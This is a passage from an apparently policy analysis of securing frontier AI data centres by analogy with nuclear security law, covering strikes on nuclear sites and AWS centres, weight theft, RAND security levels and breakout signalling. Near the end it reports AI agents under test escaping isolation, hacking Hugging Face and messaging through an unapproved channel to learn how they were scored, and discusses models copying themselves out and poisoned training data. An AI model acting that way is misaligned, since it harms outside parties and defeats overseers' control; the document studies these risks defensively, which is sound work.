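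Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Some argue that it turned a slow, uncertain effort into the much larger secret programme that inspectors found in 1991. If they are right, the attack also made the inspectors' work harder.

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. Few governments protested, and the UN Security Council did not condemn anyone. Syria had hidden the building from inspectors, so other governments had little reason to defend it as a peaceful facility.

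The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's Natanz plant without an air strike. It entered the plant's control systems and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers identified it in 2010, and most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. A rule against attacks is of little use to a state that cannot prove who attacked it. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force. They disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force. Iran never got a ruling on either question.

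The war in Ukraine has tested Article 56, which binds both Russia and Ukraine as parties to Additional Protocol I. On 4 March 2022 Russian troops fought their way into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, and a training building caught fire. Since then shelling and drones have struck the site, and damage to power lines has repeatedly left it dependent on emergency generators for cooling. Each side blames the other for most of these incidents. The reactors are shut down, and there has been no major release of radiation.

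Article 56 has been partly effective there at best. It does not forbid an army from occupying a plant. Once Russian soldiers were inside, they controlled the guards, gates and staff that physical protection depends on. Interfax-Ukraine's *Sybiha*, which reports a statement by Ukraine's foreign minister, names three plant employees held by Russia, one of them since 2022. According to the minister, 63 countries voted at the September 2026 General Conference for a resolution that calls for Russian forces to leave the plant and for Ukraine to regain full control.

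### The attacks on Iran and the diplomacy in Vienna

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. According to Newsday, Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb and that it could not allow this. Article 56 did not bind either attacker, and it would not have covered an enrichment plant anyway. The Agency measured no rise in radiation outside the sites. The attacks disrupted inspections more, because the Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

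That September, Iran asked the General Conference to respond. Its draft resolution "strongly condemned" the attacks as a clear violation of international law. Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela co-sponsored it, according to L'Orient Today. The Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the American representative, Howard Solomon, said the draft gave a "deeply inaccurate picture of recent events". Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, complained that Washington was pressuring other countries and using its influence over the Agency's budget. Iran deferred the draft to the next year's conference before any vote, saying that several members had asked it to.

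The attackers struck again before that conference met. Nuclear facilities were among the targets in the 2026 war, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That September, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any sanctions on Iran, while the United States can veto any condemnation of the bombing. In 1981 the Council was able to agree on what had happened at Osirak. It now has permanent members on both sides of the dispute, so neither Iran's breaches nor the attacks on it are likely to lead to a binding decision.

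Eight days after the board's vote, 15 countries issued a joint statement in Vienna. Tehran Times' *15 nations call for ban on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities* lists Iran, China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq, the owner of Osirak, among the signatories. The full text, published by Tabnak, cites Resolution 487 and the Agency's earlier resolutions, and says that nobody should ever attack or threaten peaceful facilities under safeguards. The signatories warn that silence would make such attacks normal.

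A small fraction of the Agency's members issued the joint statement, which needed no vote. Russia signed it while its troops occupied Zaporizhzhia. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quotes Russia's mission as saying that members at the conference failed to adopt any of the five resolutions they traditionally pass. The resolution on Ukraine was presumably not one of the five.

Almost all these rules protect only "peaceful" facilities, and attackers usually dispute that their target is peaceful. Israel did so with Osirak, and both attackers did so with Iran's plants. Safeguards are supposed to settle such disputes, but years of inspections at Iran's main sites had not convinced Israel. Each violation also weakens the rules, because inspectors leave, outsiders know less about the remaining material, and the next attacker can cite that uncertainty as a reason to strike.

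### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war of 2026 also brought the first widely reported military attacks on large commercial data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Reuters carried the company's first confirmation the next day in *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE and Bahrain facilities* (Rajan, 2026). AWS then said that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites and that a strike nearby had damaged the Bahrain site, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) gives the same account.

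AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power, cooling and networks, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region had three zones, and the drones knocked out two. Water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that the design can survive the loss of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several. Several large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the delivery company Careem reported disruption.

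Much of the damage was permanent. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. According to SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, Iranian attacks in March and April had damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain again. SMEX also cites civil-society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The evidence for the Tehran strikes is weaker because it includes no confirmation from an owner.

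Iran's motive is less certain than the damage. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). But according to AWS, no drone hit that site directly. The drone may have missed, or Iran may have been aiming at something else and claimed the data centre afterwards. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests broader aims, such as harming America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. Iran also listed other sites, belonging to companies such as Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026).

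The strikes are not a case of MAIM, because no public evidence shows that the three AWS sites trained frontier models or that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building one. They do show that cheap drones can put large data centres out of action for months. Kahn notes that the usual fences, cameras and access controls are meant to stop people on the ground, while cooling units and generators stand exposed outside. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the Gulf might need missile defence, in which case their owners would be protecting them against a state.

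It is also unclear who would pay for such defences. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds no legal framework that sets out what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Data centres have no equivalent of Article 56. During a war they come under the general rule that an enemy may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a building becomes a military objective only if it effectively contributes to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This rule is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the Protocol.

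A data centre that trains a large language model, runs a public chatbot and stores a city's medical records is a civilian object in wartime. If its owner then lets an army use some of its computers to analyse drone footage and choose targets, the data centre can become a lawful target, because it contributes to military action and disabling it would give an enemy a definite advantage.

If the army instead copies the trained model and runs it elsewhere, the data centre does not remain a lawful target merely because the model was trained there. It is a lawful target if the army is using it to update the model, or if its future military use is practically certain. A contract between the owner and the army is not enough unless the army uses that particular building. American law and policy mostly keep sensitive military data in the United States or on American bases, so AWS's work for the Pentagon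 is weak evidence of what was happening in its Gulf buildings.

Designating a site as critical infrastructure would not change the result. As another Just Security analysis points out, words such as "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect here, and there is no agreed list of protected objects.

The law is harder to apply when a data centre has both civilian and military users. Under the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective even if the army uses only a few servers. The attacker must still check that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive compared with the military advantage, but states disagree about what to count. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker who cannot hit the military parts of the building separately need not count damage to the civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker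 must count it. On the first view, the attacker could ignore damage to the imaginary centre's medical servers themselves. Under either view, it would have to count foreseeable patient deaths caused by a hospital losing its records, but not customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day.

If an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one building may achieve little, so the same amount of civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that backups do not affect the earlier question of whether destroying the building offers a definite advantage. An army that spreads its work across many sites could therefore turn more of them into targets. Some may be in neutral countries, which could then be drawn into the war.

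Lawyers disagree about whether the Gulf strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that they were probably war crimes. The Just Security article argues that outsiders know too little about who was using the buildings to judge. That caution seems right, but it does not support Iran's stated reason for the strikes, which was to find out what the data centres did. An attacker must establish that a building is a military objective before striking it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt.

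States that use data centres must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by keeping military work in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained units that the Pentagon can install away from civilian systems. But companies own most of the best AI hardware, and Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it abilities that state-owned centres can't match. An AI developer that sells the same model to banks and armies would find full separation expensive.

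These rules apply only once a war has begun. A government that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime because it feared the AI system being trained there would first have to justify using force. A rival's lead in AI is not an armed attack, so the government would need an argument much like the one Israel made about Osirak, which the Security Council unanimously rejected.

### Copying weights without breaking anything

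Most attacks on an AI site will probably use computer intrusion instead of explosives. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Others are that states should protect their own critical infrastructure and help when another state's comes under attack.

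Each government decides what counts as critical infrastructure. The United States lists 16 critical sectors, and American Security Project notes that data centres are not one of them, though some fall under other sectors. Even if data centres were clearly listed, the norm would not cover the theft of model weights, because it concerns damage and interrupted service, and copying weights causes neither.

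In 2015 the G20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that no country should conduct or support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. This pledge could apply to stealing AI model weights for commercial gain, but it is non-binding and does not cover spying for military purposes. A government that stole weights could claim that it wanted them for its army.

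International law might still forbid the intrusion as a breach of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, finds that governments disagree about how much harm an intrusion must cause to count as a breach. For France and the African Union, it is enough that a state accesses computers in another country without authorisation. The *Tallinn Manual* and most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with the work of government. The United Kingdom doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercing another state. The United States has avoided a clear position. The table applies these views to three ways of attacking an AI site.

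| What the intruder does | France and the African Union | *Tallinn Manual* | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model weights and leaves everything running | Breach of sovereignty | Probably no breach | Probably lawful, because it coerces nobody |
| Corrupts training data so that the model learns a hidden fault | Breach of sovereignty | Disputed, at least until the fault appears | Probably lawful, unless it coerces the victim |
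| Destroys the cooling system with malicious code | Breach of sovereignty | Breach of sovereignty | May break the bans on coercion or force |

Whether the intrusion broke international law affects how the victim may respond. If it did, the victim may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. If it didn't, the victim can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or prosecute the hackers, but all of these come after the weights have been stolen.

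Kurosaki argues that AI puts the United States and Britain in an awkward position. Both have kept the law loose so that their own intelligence agencies can enter foreign networks, but this leaves their AI companies with little legal protection. He cites the 2015 theft of background records on more than 21 million people from a US government personnel office. US officials linked the intruders to China, and a former head of the CIA called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks this attitude is harder to maintain for model weights, because a thief who takes them gets the capability itself, not just information about it. The US government briefly imposed export controls on advanced weights on national-security grounds, then rescinded them in May 2025.

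He expects customary law to move towards the stricter French and African view. There are reasons to doubt this. Custom depends heavily on the practice of the states most affected, and the most capable cyber powers still enter each other's networks. China and Russia invoke sovereignty in principle while denying the intrusions others attribute to them. A new UN forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026 and could take up the question, but the United States opposed giving it a dedicated group on international law.

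## What protecting an AI site requires, and against whom

International law gives the owner of stolen model weights little help, so the owner has to prevent the theft. The security required depends on who might attempt it. Nuclear regulators specify that adversary in a design basis threat. Laws that impose security duties on AI developers are still new, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a scale that RAND published in 2024.

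### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies about ways to steal a model's weights. The resulting list has 38 methods, including guessed passwords, bribery, tampered equipment, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the site. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by the resources they can put into one operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each group. The table summarises these definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

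| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with good access | Months | Up to $1 million |
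| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

By definition, a site at SL1 to SL4 should "likely" stop its attackers, but an SL5 site is only one whose owner could plausibly claim to stop most of them. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 attacks a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

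Nuclear regulators seldom require operators to go past the middle of this scale. The minimum threat that NTI proposes for power plants corresponds roughly to SL3. SL4 and SL5 require a company to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as software updates and a second login step. At SL2 a company keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, records sensitive access and hires outsiders to test its defences. Planning for disloyal staff begins at SL3. The company cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that resists copying, and has guards sweep the building for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4 the company moves the most important safeguards from software into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

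At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, everyone who enters is supervised, and security takes priority over keeping the service running. The copies of a model that serve customers need some outside connection, and RAND did not have a complete solution for securing them.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. States stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about, so any single layer may already be useless against a state.

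The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights has to be limited to the low tens of people, and whether limits on outgoing data work at all. SL4 and SL5 therefore depend more on judgement than does the rating of a plutonium vault, which engineers can base partly on tests of doors and sensors.

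### Rooms without windows

RAND listed measures for SL5 but did not specify the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to specify it. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as construction and chip design. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

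The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Any computer with a network path to the protected weights must stay in a Red Zone, an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. The walls block sound and radio signals, because a spy outside could reconstruct data from the computers' faint emissions. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

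Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Vetting ranges from basic checks to interviews with employees and the people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state, or whether governments will have to help.

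The network has no connection to the internet. The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, smaller networks within it that run only code staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Code that AI systems write for research experiments runs on confined machines elsewhere, without direct access to the weights.

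These rules conflict with the way companies are building data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. Linking sites this way may be infeasible under the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that companies might instead carry drives between sites once a day.

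Their draft also calls for AI chips that companies can't yet buy. Each chip should decrypt weights only inside itself, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer learns nothing about them, and should prove its identity to other chips and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of these functions, and manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

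Models learn from outside data, and an attacker could plant material in it that creates a hidden fault. Staff must hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it before use, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best existing screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

### Gaps in the ordinary standards

Most companies start from general computer security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used ones with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and concludes that none was designed for such a site. For example, an ordinary data centre inspects traffic as it enters or leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside it, too fast for the usual inspection tools.

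During long training runs, engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let them restart after a fault. These copies are portable and can be stolen, yet common standards contain little about protecting them. When a monitor raises an alarm, halting the run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to let the run continue.

The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls until a dedicated standard exists. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft the same way. The foundation also wants agreed terms for incidents such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of a training run.

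NIST's draft, open for comment from July to September 2026, covers only the computing environment. The site perimeter, buildings, power, cooling, supply chain and staffing belong to a separate effort. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log requests from outside, to check every user and program continuously, even after granting access, and to require human approval for critical actions. They worry about the small processors that let administrators control a server remotely, because an attacker who takes one over can gain control beneath the operating system and keep it even after a complete reinstallation. They also count AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, among a site's possible insiders.

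INFCIRC/225 also began as technical advice without legal force, but it came from an international agency, and its readers included governments on both sides of the Cold War. The AI documents are American. The SL5 draft tells companies to follow American rules for classified facilities and encryption, and suggests equipment certified by the National Security Agency where available. A Chinese laboratory could copy the shielding and the double doors, but it would be very unlikely to install encryption equipment approved by an American intelligence agency.

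### Where developers stand

These sources contain no audit that places a named company on RAND's scale. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and the 2026 draft still treats it as a goal for the end of the decade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel scale for protecting research secrets. They think most leading developers may already take the measures in its lowest levels, and that companies could probably begin on the third level now.

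*Accelerating AI Data Center Security* gives a worse outlook. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts for it and reports that new data centres are "not on track" to withstand attacks by advanced states. Together, these judgements suggest that developers are somewhere around SL2, perhaps with parts of SL3, and well short of SL5. This is an inference from what analysts expect, and some companies may be more secure than they disclose.

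Incentives explain part of the shortfall. A company loses money if a competitor copies its model, but the wider harm falls on others. It may also choose not to report a breach. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, without links to a foreign government. A nuclear operator that followed IAEA advice would have reported a comparable breach to its regulator, whoever was responsible.

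### The nuclear principles at an AI site

People disagree about whether nuclear rules can guide AI. Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history, on subjects from the early control of a new technology to international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that a historical comparison can inform policy even when the technologies differ a great deal. But a review of works that use the analogy will mostly include authors who found it useful, so the number of works shows that the analogy is popular but not whether it is sound.

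Critics object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose and AI has thousands, that private companies lead in AI whereas governments built the bomb, and that software spreads more easily than uranium. The first two objections are strongest against treating a model as a weapon or confining AI to a few countries. They matter less for physical protection, because a power reactor is also a useful machine, often in private hands, that becomes dangerous if someone steals from it or attacks it. The third objection is more serious, because some nuclear rules don't work for something so easily copied. It is therefore fairest to judge the rules one by one, as the table does. Its verdicts are inferences from the standards above, and its letters refer to the Fundamental Principles of the amended Convention.

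| Nuclear rule | At a frontier AI site | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible state with a competent regulator (A, C, D) | A government can license sites and inspect them | Carries over |
| The operator's prime responsibility (E) | The developer and the data-centre owner may be different companies | Carries over, once the law says who the operator is |
| Security culture (F) | Staff report lapses, and managers accept slower work | Carries over |
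| Graded approach (H) | Protection rises with what a model can do | Carries over, with new categories |
| Defence in depth (I) | RAND's two, four or eight independent layers | Carries over |
| Plans and drills (K) | Testers try to steal the weights | Carries over |
| Protection based on the current threat (G) | The attackers include states, and possibly the model itself | Needs changing |
| Responsibility during international transport (B) | Weights can cross a border by cable in hours | Needs changing |
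| Confidentiality (L) | Defences need secrecy, but rivals will want to see more | Needs changing |
| Accounting for material | A thief leaves the original in place | Fails |
| Recovery of stolen material | The thief can make more copies | Fails |
| Warning states that radiation may reach | Damage to the site releases none | Fails |

AI models are harder to grade than the table suggests. The Convention sorts plutonium by weight, and two kilograms will be as dangerous in 20 years as they are today. A model's danger depends on what it can do, which testers have to estimate, and on what else is available. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls to an eighth in two years, so a model that deserves the strictest protection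 now might need much less later. The SL5 draft also lets each company decide which of its models qualify, whereas the Convention doesn't let holders of nuclear material choose their own category.

Drills are easier to adapt to AI sites. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for an elite outside team that knows the company's designs to attack its defences, and at SL4 testers repeatedly try to remove the weights. These exercises serve the same purpose as force-on-force tests at nuclear plants. They may be easier to arrange because they don't require a simulated armed attack, but a team of hired testers can't fully imitate an attacker with 1,000 people and a billion dollars.

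### Theft that leaves nothing missing

Careful weighing can reveal that an employee is taking plutonium from a nuclear plant. A similar inventory check would not reveal that an employee had copied an AI model, because the company would still have all its data. The closest equivalent to nuclear material accounting is a record of every copy of the model, everyone who used each copy, and all data that left the building.

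The size of the file helps defenders. IAPS notes that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorise and hard to remove unnoticed. A thief copying a 2-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, would need about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

Delay helps here, as in the plutonium vault, because an alarm is useful only if the guards can still act on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff check outgoing traffic once a day, each check has an independent 10% chance of noticing the theft, and staff need 12 hours to confirm the alarm and cut the connection. A check can then stop the copying only if more than 12 hours of it remain.

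| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Checks that come early enough | Chance of stopping the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 18 | 0.85 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 184 | Over 0.99 |

Over a 10-megabit connection, the thief gets past all 18 useful checks with probability 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 0.15. A slower connection delays the thief, as a thicker wall behind a sensor would, and the delay helps even when each check is likely to miss the theft. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the speed limit, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

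The method works only if the weights are much larger than anything the site needs to send out. A ten-megabit connection can carry roughly 200,000 words of text per second, plenty for a research group but perhaps too little for a public service that also produces images and video. A thief could also compress the model by storing each number with a quarter of the bits, which would cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6 with some loss of quality. The limit applies only to the cable, and two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. Radiation detectors at a nuclear plant's exits can pick up plutonium, but a drive emits nothing that would give it away, so guards have to search people for it.

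Some thefts don't involve the weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. Thieves who do this use the service as a customer would, so walls and vetted staff don't stop them. Research ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an employee can give one away in a conversation or a conference talk. Their main remedy is to divide knowledge among teams so that few people know everything, which slows leaks but also slows the research.

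Recovery, like accounting, fails because model weights can be copied. Police who seize a stolen container of plutonium end the danger from it, but they can't know how many copies were made of the weights on a stolen drive. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. After a theft, governments could still limit the damage by warning each other and trying to deny the thief the chips to run the model.

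### Damage that stays at home

Sabotage at a reactor can release radiation that endangers people in other countries, which is why the Convention requires warnings to neighbours. An attack on an AI site releases nothing comparable. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf harmed customers but gave neighbouring governments no reason to prepare their hospitals.

A rival country may even benefit from damage to an AI site, because a fire that ruins a training run gives the rival's laboratories more time. The rival therefore has little reason to want the site's fire doors inspected, whereas everyone downwind of a nuclear reactor wants its cooling system to keep working.

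Hidden sabotage comes closer to the nuclear case. If an attacker secretly corrupts a widely used model, the fault reaches users in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. Guo and Tomlinson recount a similar attack on software in December 2022, when attackers slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a free toolkit that AI developers use around the world. States share an interest in preventing that kind of contamination, but the interest doesn't extend to the model that worries them most, one that a rival builds in secret and keeps for itself.

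Ordinary faults can also hide sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that some defective chips produce wrong answers without any error message. A government whose project keeps failing may suspect a rival when the cause is a bad batch of chips. Good fault records would therefore help protect the model, and could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

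### The attacker as treaty partner

When governments negotiated the nuclear Convention, they were mostly thinking of terrorists and criminals, who were not represented in the talks. SL5 assumes an attack that only a few states could carry out, and any worthwhile agreement on frontier AI sites would need those states' consent. IAPS names China and Russia as likely attackers of Western data centres, and recommends moving the supply of key components out of China. An American negotiator who proposed SL5 as an international standard would be asking China to help design security measures against both Chinese and American spies.

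China might still agree if it valued its own secrets as much as the ones it could steal. Two equal rivals could both gain by making theft harder, because each would lose fewer secrets to the other. The bargain is worse for a state that is behind, since it has more to steal and less to protect.

An AI site may need protection from its own country's government as well as from foreign ones. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services carry out operations at home. The nuclear rules make the state responsible for the guards, but at an AI site the same state may want to get past them. That would be a problem if companies turned out to need the state's help to vet their staff.

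States could avoid this difficulty by agreeing on common rules only for SL3, which covers criminals, terrorists and insiders, and leaving each government to handle protection against other states. The nuclear regime likewise leaves defense against foreign armies to governments. But SL3 would not stop theft by other states, which developers and their governments fear most. A company would have to add SL4 and SL5 measures on its own, and it could not cite international approval for them if a rival asked what they were for.

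### A danger that rivals share

Radiation gave governments a reason to care about security in other countries. For AI, the most obvious comparable reason is that terrorists or criminals could steal a model's weights. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A pathogen made with the help of a model stolen from one country could spread to every other.

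Rival governments seem able to study this danger together. Representatives from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, and the published list includes China but not the United States. The panel gave technical advice and endorsed no policy, so its existence doesn't show that those governments would accept inspections or obligations.

The risk of theft by terrorists gives only limited support to a security regime for frontier sites. RAND places well-funded terrorists at SL3, so the threat they pose doesn't justify the shielding and isolation of SL5. Developers also publish the weights of some strong models. If one of these would serve a terrorist nearly as well as the best models, guarding the best ones does little to prevent terrorism. A government that cited terrorism to demand strict security for its neighbour's models would have to explain why its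 own companies publish theirs.

The other candidate is a model that acts outside the bounds its developer set. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and had meant to keep isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that hundreds of agents had taken part and had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

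The incident is good evidence that a containment failure at one company can harm outsiders, as a reactor leak can. It is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is developing, because the agents broke into computers, which is far less serious than a model escaping with its own weights or endangering lives. Still, the victim had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests, and a future victim could be in a rival country.

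The danger of a model acting on its own also supports stricter protection than terrorism does. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against such a model overlap substantially with defences against states, although their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. An isolated network gives a model no route to another company. A limit on outgoing data slows a model that is copying itself, as it does a spy, and requiring two people's approval makes it harder for the model to succeed by deceiving one of them. Soundproof walls and shielding against emissions mainly protect against foreign spies. An agreement could therefore start with the measures that keep a model in, which a rival state has its own reasons to want, and leave the rest to each state.

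Even so, containment addresses only some of the fears behind MAIM. Tighter isolation makes a loss of control less likely, but it gives a government no reason to worry less about an obedient system under a rival's control.

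## Whether agreed security rules could reveal preparation for a breakout

When a government sees a rival put an AI data centre underground, it wants to know whether the rival is preparing a breakout or only fears an attack. Building underground is evidence that the rival is preparing a breakout only if states preparing one are more likely to build underground than other states are.

According to *Dual Use Deception*, the amount of monitoring that states need depends on how easily they can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. These uses are hard to distinguish in data centres, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a military model the next without changing how the building looks.

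### What a protective measure reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the comparison exact. Let p be the observer's initial suspicion that a rival is preparing a breakout. Let b be the chance that a state preparing a breakout would adopt some protective measure, and o the chance that any other state would. After seeing the measure, the observer's suspicion should be

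p × b / [p × b + (1 − p) × o].

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is preparing a breakout, and that 60% of states preparing one would bury their data centre, compared with 5% of other states. Among 1,000 such rivals, 60 of the 100 preparing a breakout would bury their data centre, and so would 45 of the other 900. Of the 105 rivals with buried data centres, 60 would therefore be preparing a breakout, so an observer who sees a buried data centre should raise the estimate from 10% to about 57%.

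Guards and staff vetting reveal much less, because nearly every state uses them. If 95% of states preparing a breakout and 90% of other states use them, observing them raises the probability that a state is preparing a breakout only from 10% to about 10.5%.

Now suppose that governments agree on security rules that recommend burying facilities as a defence against drones and missiles, and that states follow the advice at the same rates of 95% and 90%. Burial then also leaves suspicion at 10.5%. An honest state can shelter its facilities without looking guilty, but so can a state preparing a breakout, and other governments lose one of their better warning signs.

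Inspecting how a state uses its chips could replace that warning. Suppose 95% of honest states would pass such an inspection, but only 20% of states preparing a breakout would. The table shows the effect of passing or failing when a state has also adopted a security measure that the rules have made normal.

| What the observer sees | Chance if preparing a breakout | Chance otherwise | Suspicion afterwards |
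|---|---|---|---|
| Burial, with no agreed rules | 60% | 5% | About 57% |
| Guards and vetting | 95% | 90% | About 10.5% |
| Burial, once rules make it normal | 95% | 90% | About 10.5% |
| Normal burial, and the state passes inspection | 20% | 95% | About 2.4% |
| Normal burial, and the state fails or refuses inspection | 80% | 5% | About 65% |

The last two rows give the chances of passing or failing, and start from the 10.5% left by normal burial.

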